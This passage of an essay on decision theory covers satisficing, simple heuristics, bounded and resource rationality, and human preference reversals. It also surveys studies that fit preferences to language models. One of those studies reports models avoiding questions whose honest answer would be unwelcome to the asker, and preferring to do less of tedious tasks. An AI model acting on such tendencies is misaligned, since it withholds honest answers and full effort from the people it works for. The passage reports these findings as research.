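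That figure is one person's result, and real managers can't ask a computer which targets are feasible. The experiment shows that someone can do very well by this method with accurate answers about what is feasible. Selten (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, also reports that people who kept the same goals for longer tended to earn more. Some participants whose targets had stopped changing departed from the theory to look for a more profitable plan.

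Another of Selten's experiments suggests why setting goals might help. Participants ran a financial institution that could go bankrupt in a rare crisis. Those who only chose investments took more and more risk while no crisis came. Others also had to set targets, such as the level of loan defaults they wanted to be able to survive, and they increased their risk less. Selten argues that having to set a target made people realise they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods.

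### Rules that ignore information

Simon and Selten recommend simple procedures because people can't carry out better ones. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and claims that a simple rule can predict better than a method that uses all the information, even if calculating takes no effort. One such rule is take-the-best. Someone who wants to guess which of two cities is larger looks at the most reliable clue first, perhaps whether either city is a capital. If only one of them is, she picks that one and stops. Otherwise, she moves on to the next clue.

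In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives a weight to every clue. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices. They fitted each method to half of each data set and tested its predictions on the other half. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the new data, regression was right 68% of the time and take-the-best 71%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

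Regression lost more accuracy because its weights partly reflected chance patterns in the first half that didn't recur in the second. The researchers had also reduced every clue to a yes or a no, which discarded detail that regression might have used. An ideal agent, unlike regression, would know that a small sample can mislead and would allow for it. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best is equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions. In their simulations, models between the simple rule and ordinary regression predicted best. Simple rules are therefore a sensible choice for someone with little data and no statistical help, but their success doesn't show that an ideal agent should ignore information.

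### The best way to search

A satisficer has to decide how good is good enough, and in simple cases we can calculate the answer. Suppose that offers for some object arrive one at a time, that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and that each look costs 2. If the seller already has an offer of *r*, the next one will beat it with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and by (100 − *r*)/2 on average when it does. The expected improvement from one more look is therefore

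(100 − *r*)² / 200.

This equals the cost of 2 when *r* is 80, so she should refuse any offer below 80 and accept any above it. One offer in five will qualify, so she needs five looks on average, at a cost of 10. Acceptable offers average 90, so her expected net gain is 80.

The stopping level equals the expected gain for a reason Simon had worked out for the house seller. The best acceptance price on any day is the expected value of waiting, because accepting an offer is better than waiting only when the offer exceeds that value.

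The table compares this rule with some others. For the rules that fix the number of looks in advance, earlier offers are assumed to stay open.

| Way of searching | Average offer taken | Average cost of looking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| See 20 offers and take the best | 95.2 | 40 | 55.2 |
| See 6 offers and take the best | 85.7 | 12 | 73.7 |
| Start with a level of 95 and lower it by 5 after each refusal | 86.8 | 10.6 | 76.2 |
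| Accept the first offer of at least 70 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| Accept the first offer of at least 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

The seller who examines 20 offers gets the highest price but one of the lowest net gains. Six is the best number of offers to fix in advance, but a stopping rule does better, because a seller who commits to six pays to examine them all even if the first offer is 99.

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian applied this idea to machines in 1995 and called it bounded optimality. A computer with a given speed and memory can run only certain programs. *V*(*l*) is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs program *l* in its environment, including the results of any delay. The bounded optimal program is the one with the highest *V*(*l*) among those the machine can run. A chess program that would find the perfect move only after its clock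 runs out has a low *V*(*l*), and one that finds a weaker move in time may be optimal.

Resource rationality is a similar idea about human minds. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that psychologists should ask which mental strategy gives the best results once the time and effort it takes are counted against it. They use this to explain some apparent mistakes. For example, people who estimate a number by adjusting a first guess usually end up too close to that guess. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people stop adjusting when a little more accuracy isn't worth the time. With two colleagues, they ran experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors separately. As the theory predicts, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

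Both approaches bring back the ideal model, because the agent (or its designer) now chooses among procedures instead of offers, and the best procedure is the one with the highest expected utility. Simon partly agreed. He wrote that to say which of two procedures is more rational, we usually have to construct a broader standard that covers both, but he denied that a limited chooser can apply that standard. A seller can't calculate the best acceptance price without nearly complete information about future offers. Simon expected her to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without calculating probabilities. The fourth row of the table is a crude version of this, and it gets within four points of the optimum.

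The best procedure also depends on which limits we treat as fixed. Simon pointed out that part of what a theorist calls an agent's environment may be inside its own body, such as its top running speed. Guessing may be the best a shopper can do if we treat her poor arithmetic as fixed, but perhaps not if she could have brought a calculator. Evidence about behaviour may not settle which limits to treat as fixed. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent into different parts.

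### Deciding how to decide

A seller who guesses a stopping level of 70 loses only 1.7 compared with one who calculates the best level, 80. The calculation is therefore worth less than a single extra look. A seller who finds the algebra more trouble than that should guess, but she has to do the algebra to learn how little it is worth.

This regress worried Savage when he considered treating calculation as one more act. In *Ties*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2024) traces the discussion to a 1921 footnote by the economist Frank Knight. Knight described a boy picking and eating berries without drawing any utility curves, and remarked that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. In 1996 the economist John Conlisk stated the difficulty more formally. Let *P* be the original problem and *F*(*P*) the same problem with the effort of solving *P*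 included. Solving *F*(*P*) also takes effort, so we get *F*(*F*(*P*)), and so on without end. Stopping after one step looks arbitrary, because *F*(*F*(*P*)) or even *F*(*P*) may be harder to solve than *P*.

Weatherson responds that a rational person does what solves *F*(*P*) but doesn't have to work out that it does. She only needs habits that lead her to the right procedure. He thinks every theory of rationality needs something like this, because a finite creature that had to consult a rule before following any rule could never start.

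Weatherson borrows a joke of Conlisk's about Martian economists to explain why we should stop at *F*(*P*) and not at *P*. The Martians assume that everyone has all the information but can't always work out what follows from it. If someone proposes adding ignorance to their models, they can object that an ignorant agent won't know how ignorant she is, and so has a further problem, and another after that. Economists on Earth would answer that the agent should do the best she can given what she knows, whether or not she knows how much that is. Weatherson thinks we should give the same answer to the objection about the time and effort that thinking takes.

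His main example is a shopper called David, who needs chickpeas, milk and eggs. Each costs $5 and carries a small risk of being bad. David picks up the nearest can of chickpeas that isn't badly damaged, checks the date on the milk, which is in large print, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. A perfect maximiser would also have to compare the cans, because one with a slightly more faded label may be older and so a tiny bit more likely to be bad. Finding the best can would take more effort than the difference is worth, so David uses a simple model of the shop in which all undamaged cans are safe. He knows the model isn't strictly true, and he doesn't make the same assumption about eggs, because lifting the lid takes only a second.

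The economist Miles Kimball suggested that someone might spend one afternoon deciding how carefully to compare products on all future shopping trips. Weatherson thinks there are better ways to spend the time. He considers David rational if he shops as he would have after such an afternoon.

This lets us judge David but gives him little advice. Telling him to have the habits that a good analysis would recommend doesn't help him decide whether to turn the egg carton over as well. Ordinary expected utility theory has a similar problem, though. Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that people are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own degrees of belief, their utilities and even the acts available to them. So they can't reliably tell what the ordinary theory requires of them either. David can at least learn from the one time he turned a carton over and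 the eggs ended up on the floor.

### Explaining the price of petrol

If David shouldn't choose as the ideal agent does, we might wonder what the ideal agent is for. Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, answers that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides. On his view, we study such deciders because they help explain what real people do when the differences between them and us are small enough to ignore. He rejects the common view that the theory describes how we should decide and that its purpose is to improve our decisions.

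Two examples from Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* show how such an explanation works. Four petrol stations on a busy corner nearly always charge the same price, to a tenth of a cent, although they aren't colluding and have different costs. The explanation is that a station charging more than its rivals would lose all its customers. This follows if drivers learn every price without effort, always prefer to save money and don't care which station they use. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, Weatherson reads the first as saying that drivers learn prices easily enough, which is true and still explains why the prices match. But assuming that drivers learn prices without effort would ruin an explanation of why the stations have such big signs, because the signs are there to make prices easier to find out.

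The other example concerns auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. The economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found that companies already drilling next to a tract made large profits when they bid for it, while companies without a neighbouring tract made roughly nothing. To explain this, they used a game in which one bidder knows what the tract is worth and the other knows only that it is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to, say, $100 million. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the informed company bids half the true value, and the uninformed company bids a random amount between zero and $50 million.

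Suppose the uninformed company bids $30 million. It wins only if its rival bid less, which happens only if the tract is worth less than $60 million. Such tracts are worth $30 million on average, so the company breaks even, as it would with any other bid in its range. The informed company makes a profit whenever it wins. If the uninformed company stopped bidding, its rival could win with a bid of one penny, and then the uninformed company would have reason to bid again. Weatherson suggests that real companies might end up close to this equilibrium because they are very rational, because they worry that their strategies will leak, or because the companies that bid differently have gone out of business.

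A company that took this as advice could lose a lot of money. If the informed rival isn't ideal and bids nine tenths of the true value, a $30 million bid wins only tracts worth less than about $33 million. Those tracts are worth about $17 million on average, so the uninformed company loses about $13 million each time it wins.

Imitation can also go wrong when there is no rival. In *Ties*, Weatherson imagines a prize for correctly announcing whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth. For a small fee, the contestant can use a computer that always gets the answer right. Say the prize is $100 and the fee is $5. An agent with unlimited powers of reasoning would announce the answer at once, without paying. A person who copies this agent has to guess, and if she is right half the time, she wins $50 on average. She would do better to pay for the computer and take home $95.

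Psychologists have looked for evidence that trying to maximise makes people worse off. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues reported that shoppers who look for the best option are less happy with their choices and their lives than those who settle for one that is good enough. A later study of careers found that maximisers earned higher salaries but were less satisfied with their jobs. Weatherson is cautious about these results, because the effect disappeared under another way of sorting people into the two groups. Even if maximisers are less happy, it doesn't follow that any one of them would be happier if they stopped maximising. His argument about the chickpeas relies only on the time and effort it takes to compare the cans.

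### Behaving as if

In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman answered the complaint that nobody calculates expected utilities. They wrote that people facing certain kinds of choice "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the mathematics of how the balls move. On this reading, the theory's validity depends on how well it accounts for choices, not on how people say they decide or what psychologists discover.

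In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other distinguished economists were happy for others to study how people decide, but objected to calling that work economics. He thought this attitude had held economics back.

Weatherson agrees with Friedman and Savage that a false description of people can be scientifically useful. But he wants a model to explain as well as predict, and an explanation can leave out only what makes no difference to the result. A model with perfectly informed drivers explains the price of petrol because the small effort of comparing prices doesn't affect it. If the model predicted the right price for some unrelated reason, Friedman and Savage could still count it as a success, but by Weatherson's standard it wouldn't explain the price.

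Gigerenzer objects to "as if" models in general. He and the economist Nathan Berg criticised behavioural economists for adding psychological terms to the formula while still describing people as maximising something. They want models of the steps people go through. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, replies that the models favoured by Gigerenzer's school are also "as if" models. One of them, the priority heuristic, has people compare gambles first by their worst outcomes, then by the chances of those outcomes and finally by their best outcomes, stopping as soon as a difference is large enough. Moscati argues that even the mechanisms in models like this are too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. He sees nothing wrong with that and thinks such models can still help explain choices. If he is right, a rule that looks simple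 isn't necessarily a more realistic account of the mind than expected utility theory.

### Scoring a procedure

Someone who thinks decision theory sets a standard can accept nearly everything Weatherson says about David and still reply that we need the ideal to tell good procedures from bad ones. We know that a stopping level of 80 is better than examining 20 offers because we compared their expected net gains. Selten measured his participants against the profit from an exact calculation. Weatherson says that David should have habits that give good results in the long run, which requires some measure of how good the results are. In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, Weirich (2018) treats the ideal models as a starting point for normative theory, which advances by removing their idealisations where possible.

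The reply is right that we need a measure, and we can still score results as the ideal model does, by utilities and probabilities. But we shouldn't measure how closely someone resembles the ideal agent, because the contestant who pays for the computer gets the best result available to her by doing something the ideal agent would never do.

Even this kind of scoring requires numbers that a decision maker may not have. We could score the search rules because we knew that every offer between 0 and 100 was equally likely, which the seller may not know. Selten could score his participants because he paid them for total profit. A manager who cares about both profit and market share, but hasn't decided how much of one she would give up for the other, can't say that a plan achieved 94% of the best result. She can tell that a plan is worse if another would have given her more of both, but she has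 no score for comparing a plan that gives more profit with one that gives more market share.

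## Do preferences exist before the choices that show them?

A manager who can't say how much profit she would give up for market share may have no answer until she has to choose. The decision model assumes that her preference already exists and derives her choice from it, so asking about the same preference in two ways should give the same answer. Psychologists began testing this prediction with gambles around 1970, and researchers have recently run similar tests on language models.

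### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic built pairs of bets with nearly equal average values. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. (Psychologists call them the P bet and the $ bet.)

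Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Nobody played for money. Someone who prefers a bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it. Most students (83%) never made the opposite reversal. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose. Their ratings were as high for the pairs they reversed as for the others, which suggests that they weren't indifferent between the bets.

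Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and only the last answer counted. A spin of the wheel then produced an offer for the bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. A student therefore did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him, because a higher price wouldn't raise the offer and could make him miss a good one. Six students priced the other bet higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

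Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows how large a reversal could be. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. A trader who held both bets could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he said he would rather play, and then buy the safe bet back for 400. The trader would then have both bets again and 150 of the student's points.

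Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a money pump would work on them. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt about the bets. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports their later experiment in Las Vegas, which found the same reversals among casino patrons, including for bets that lose money on average.

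### An attempt to explain the reversals away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they set out to discredit it as a problem for economics and listed thirteen possible explanations. For example, the students might have had too little at stake to think hard, inflated their prices out of a habit of bargaining, or distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists.

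Grether and Plott recruited students from economics and political science classes. They paid one group a flat fee and let the other play one randomly selected decision for real money. If carelessness caused the reversals, playing for real money should have reduced them. The flat-fee group reversed 56% of their choices of the safe bet, and the group playing for real money reversed 70%. In a second experiment, Grether and Plott asked some students how much cash a bet was worth to them, without mentioning a sale, and the reversals persisted.

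The only explanation they couldn't reject was Lichtenstein and Slovic's. They also thought it the least satisfactory, because it lets people's choices depend on context.

### Building a preference to answer a question

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone pricing a bet starts with the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. He usually adjusts too little. The safe bet needs only a small adjustment, so its price comes out about right, but the long shot needs a large one and ends up overpriced. When he chooses between the two bets instead, he doesn't start from the amount he could win, because he can compare their odds and their prizes directly.

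One of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students put a higher price on the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts they could lose strongly affected their choices but not their prices. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when setting a price. Researchers who later tracked eye movements similarly found that people looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing.

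Slovic and others concluded more generally that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler (1990) illustrated the idea with a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. People can still have plenty of firm likes and dislikes under this theory. Anyone would rather have $16 than $4, for example. The theory concerns trade-offs that people haven't settled, such as how much of a chance of winning they would give up for a bigger prize.

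An agent may already have a preference even if it works out its answer only when asked. Gustafsson's calculator has definite answers to sums it has never stored. But if it gave one total when we typed the numbers and another when we read them aloud, we would stop thinking it had a definite answer. Preference reversals threaten the decision model in the same way, because the ranking we get depends on how we ask.

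### Could it be noise?

A defender of stable preferences can say that people know what they want but make mistakes in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. The table shows the four patterns of answers in their first experiment.

| | Higher price for safe bet | Higher price for long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

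Suppose that the true preference is for the safe bet in a proportion *p* of cases. Suppose also that students make errors at one fixed rate when they choose and at another fixed rate when they name prices. Call the shares in the top row *a* and *b* and those in the bottom row *c* and *d*. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits.

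This result rules out a model in which everyone is equally prone to error, but stable preferences could still produce nearly the same table. Suppose that 12% of students prefer the safe bet and choose it 95% of the time, while 88% prefer the long shot but choose it only 55% of the time, and that everyone puts a higher price on the bet they prefer. Then about 40% of answers would combine choosing the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and under 1% would show the opposite reversal. But this would mean that most students chose almost at random, which seems unlikely because they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

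O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, give a general account of what noise, or random error in people's answers, can explain. Suppose someone values a gamble at less than $14 and her errors are equally likely to go in either direction. She will choose $14 over the gamble at least half the time and price the gamble below $14 at least half the time. These proportions can differ, because people may make more errors in one task than the other. So a gap between how many people choose the safer option and how many price it higher doesn't show that anyone's preferences have changed.

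O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, 55% of the results fell within the range that stable preferences allow, and only 20% fell outside it by more than chance could explain. But this test can easily miss real instability. They also had data from 424 experiments in which the same people both made choices and stated values. When they used each person's own answers and assumed that tastes and errors follow a normal distribution, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. They point out that the assumption of a normal distribution, rather than unstable preferences, might explain the rejections.

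The errors also didn't go in the direction most researchers expected. In about half the groups, people were more cautious when choosing than when stating values, and in the other half they were less cautious. They tended to be more cautious in choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes, but less cautious when the gamble had three. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation covers bets with one tempting prize, and it isn't clear how it would extend to these results.

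### Blaming the price

Others accept that people's choices reflect their preferences but think that the prices they put on bets don't. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested this by having people choose between the two bets, and also between each bet and a sum of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved a cycle, in which someone chose the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet. About two thirds came from people putting a higher price on the long shot than their choices between it and cash implied.

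Most experiments on reversals also compare direct choices with the selling procedure that Lichtenstein and Slovic used. Collins and James (2015) argue that the reversals come from the way people have to respond, combined with randomness in their choices. If so, a procedure that makes pricing more like choosing should reduce them.

Experience can also reduce preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people bid in repeated auctions with feedback after each round. The reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds most bids agreed with the bidders' choices. People may have learned to report a preference they had all along, or they may have learned what others were bidding and based their own bids on that. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by showing bidders a false market price and seeing whether their bids followed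 it.

### Rankings fitted to language models

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without the model remembering its earlier answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this in *Utility Engineering* to look for utilities in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer A or B. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

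They then fitted a utility to every outcome by a method that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

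The fit was better for larger models, which were more decisive. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in their preferences among three randomly sampled outcomes was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

The lack of cycles doesn't show that a ranking existed before the questions. A model that always picked the outcome with more lives saved would never produce a cycle, even if it applied the rule afresh each time. Constructed preferences can be transitive if they are always constructed the same way, and here every question had the same form. The models also couldn't show a preferential gap, because they had to pick A or B. Because the results were averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always answered A would look indifferent.

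### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, a model's answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose whether to do a task a certain number of times or twice as many, such as converting 40 or 80 numbers into Roman numerals. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer. In the third, it chose between two pieces of professional work and started on the one it picked. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models had no way of knowing this would happen.

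Most models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The tasks compared needed the same amount of text, so a general tendency to write less doesn't explain the difference. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Nearly all of them preferred a category of questions called leisure, which the researchers created by letting models write whatever they liked and then writing questions that would lead to similar text. Most of the free writing was contemplative, on themes like memory and attention.

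Wang and colleagues think that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the training objectives don't easily explain them. But they couldn't check where the preferences came from, because they couldn't compare the models with versions from before the final stages of training. The leisure result also has a simple explanation. If training makes a certain kind of text especially likely when a model has no instructions, it may also make the model more likely to choose questions that call for such text.

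More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycling. This fits the prediction that capable agents will choose more consistently. However, some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or whichever came second, which can produce cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the professional work, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because choices that cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, but the figures without those models are more informative about whether a model has a ranking of tasks, since a habit of picking the first option doesn't depend on what the tasks are.

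### Preferred outcomes as rewards

People usually work for what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do the same. They first collected the models' choices between outcomes, such as saving people of various nationalities or saving giant pandas, and fitted utilities to them in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing.

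The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a sponsor who would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without knowing which outcome went with each.

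| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance. The decision model predicts that a model will do better work when this makes an outcome it prefers more likely, because better work then has a higher expected utility. Telling the models to try hard improved their work, so the result can't be explained by their already doing their best. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choices don't reveal desires of the kind that motivate people and animals.

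That conclusion assumes that the models treated the sponsor's promise as real. No pandas would actually be saved, and a model might have processed the offer as part of a writing exercise. The work was worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so the models didn't ignore the stakes altogether. But developers train models not to help with harm, and a habit from that training could lower the quality of the work without the model expecting any consequence. The researchers also hadn't tested the strongest models, because of the cost.

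*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions and uses them to predict what the models do in the last round of a game, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from behaviour most consistently on how much money the model ended up with. For the partner's money and the environment, the difference depended on the game and the model.

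### Letting a model answer "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much the form of the question matters. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They compared this ranking with one based on what the models chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. In some versions, a model could answer that it liked the two options equally or that "it depends".

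When models could decline to choose in the direct comparisons of values, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. Allowing this in the comparisons, while still forcing a choice in the dilemmas, brought the two rankings closer together. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Many of the forced answers had apparently reflected weak preferences or none. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

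This last result shows that a forced choice can make a ranking look more complete than it is. It doesn't mean that the models' values changed. The researchers left out all the neutral answers, so for some models there were few choices left to compare.

### Choices under uncertainty

Most of these studies tested preferences between guaranteed outcomes, but Savage's theory was designed for uncertain ones. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. For example, a model might choose between an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All the models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they hardly ever chose an investment that had both a lower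 average return and a higher risk than the alternative.

Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a score for every word it could produce next. If *u*ᵢ is the score for word *i*, the probability of that word is proportional to exp(*u*ᵢ/*τ*), where *τ* is a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists use the same formula to describe people who choose by utility plus random noise. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly from models whose inner workings are public.

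These preferences exist before the choice in a narrow sense, because the model scores "A" and "B" before it answers. But it calculates them in response to the question, and they depend on how the question presents the options. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score. Adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so these changes affected choices mainly when two options were close.

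Doctors have to weigh the harm of missing an illness against the harm of a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out how four models, including two versions of GPT-5, made this trade-off. In one conversation they asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition. In another they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They needed both answers because diagnosing a condition at a 30% probability suggests different priorities from diagnosing it at 90%.

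If the probability of illness is *p*, diagnosing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm. Ruling it out has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a missed illness. A model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer diagnosing the illness to ruling it out whenever *p* is above one in five. The researchers found the losses that best fitted each model's decisions. The models were fairly consistent, though far from perfectly. But they were bad at describing the losses that their decisions implied and at following instructions to use different ones.

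The models reported their beliefs more faithfully. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at patients for whom a model had reported the same probability of illness. If that number captured everything the model had taken from the facts, its diagnoses should not have predicted which of these patients were ill. They did to some extent, so the decisions used information that the reported probabilities left out. The effect was small for the strongest models.

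### How to separate the views

None of this contradicts the view that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Choosing a bet and pricing it can follow two different patterns, and the ranking that predicts 94% of a model's answers is a pattern too, even if it doesn't extend to essays. But this view gives no reason to expect a pattern in one kind of choice to extend to another. Economists rely on patterns extending in this way when they use prices to predict choices.

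Mentalism predicts that a mental state that explains people's choices will also show up in other things they do. It can explain most of the reversals if people have stable preferences but misjudge prices, as the experiment with cash suggests. Zhou and Ackerman's result is harder to explain. A mentalist would have to say that the models lack the relevant desires or didn't believe the offer.

The theory of constructed preference explains why prizes affect prices more than choices, and why the order of the options matters to a language model. It doesn't explain as easily why bids in an auction come to match people's choices, unless the auction itself helps to construct preferences.

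Those who use the model as a standard can call a reversal a mistake whatever its cause. Nine of the eleven students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eventually changed an answer, though the standard didn't determine which one they should change. Lichtenstein and Slovic were less critical, suggesting that starting from the prize may be an efficient shortcut, since the world isn't usually designed to exploit it. Their view is close to that of people who start from human limits.

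To separate noise from construction in people, an experimenter could repeat both tasks many times with the same person. If the person's preference is stable and their errors are equally likely to go either way, they would only by luck choose the safe bet most of the time and also price the long shot higher most of the time. The student in the transcript did both in all three rounds. His answers weren't independent, because the experimenter reminded him of the earlier ones before the last round. If they had been, a stable preference with even errors would have produced this result with a chance of at most one in eight.

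To tell whether people are constructing their preferences or just pricing the bets badly, the experimenter could also measure how long they will work at a dull task to win a ticket for each bet. If their choices and effort rank the bets the same way and only their prices differ, the problem is probably in the pricing. If each method gives a different but stable ranking, there is no good reason to call one of them the person's real preference.

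With language models, researchers could combine the two experiments on tasks and rewards. They could promise a model that good work on an essay will earn it one of the questions it usually chooses, and that poor work will earn it one it usually avoids. Unlike the sponsor's gift, researchers would actually deliver this reward. If the model's work improved, that would be some evidence that its choices between questions reflect what motivates it.

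Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices between investments then closely matched that attitude. In another test, researchers could train a model the same way using only questions with two options, then ask it to price investments or manage a portfolio over many steps. A mentalist would expect the new attitude to carry over to those tasks. If it appeared only when the model had to answer A or B, the training would have changed little beyond how the model answers that kind of question.

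## Does the model rule out any behaviour?

Students who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other seem to contradict themselves. But a defender of the decision model could reply that selling a ticket and playing a bet are different consequences, which the students rank differently. If a reply like this is always available, the model fits every possible pattern of choice, so we learn nothing from hearing that someone's choices fit it.

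### A hundred tickets

The usual test case is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and the prize depends on the number.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Nearly certain | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
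| 34 in 100 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 33 in 100 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

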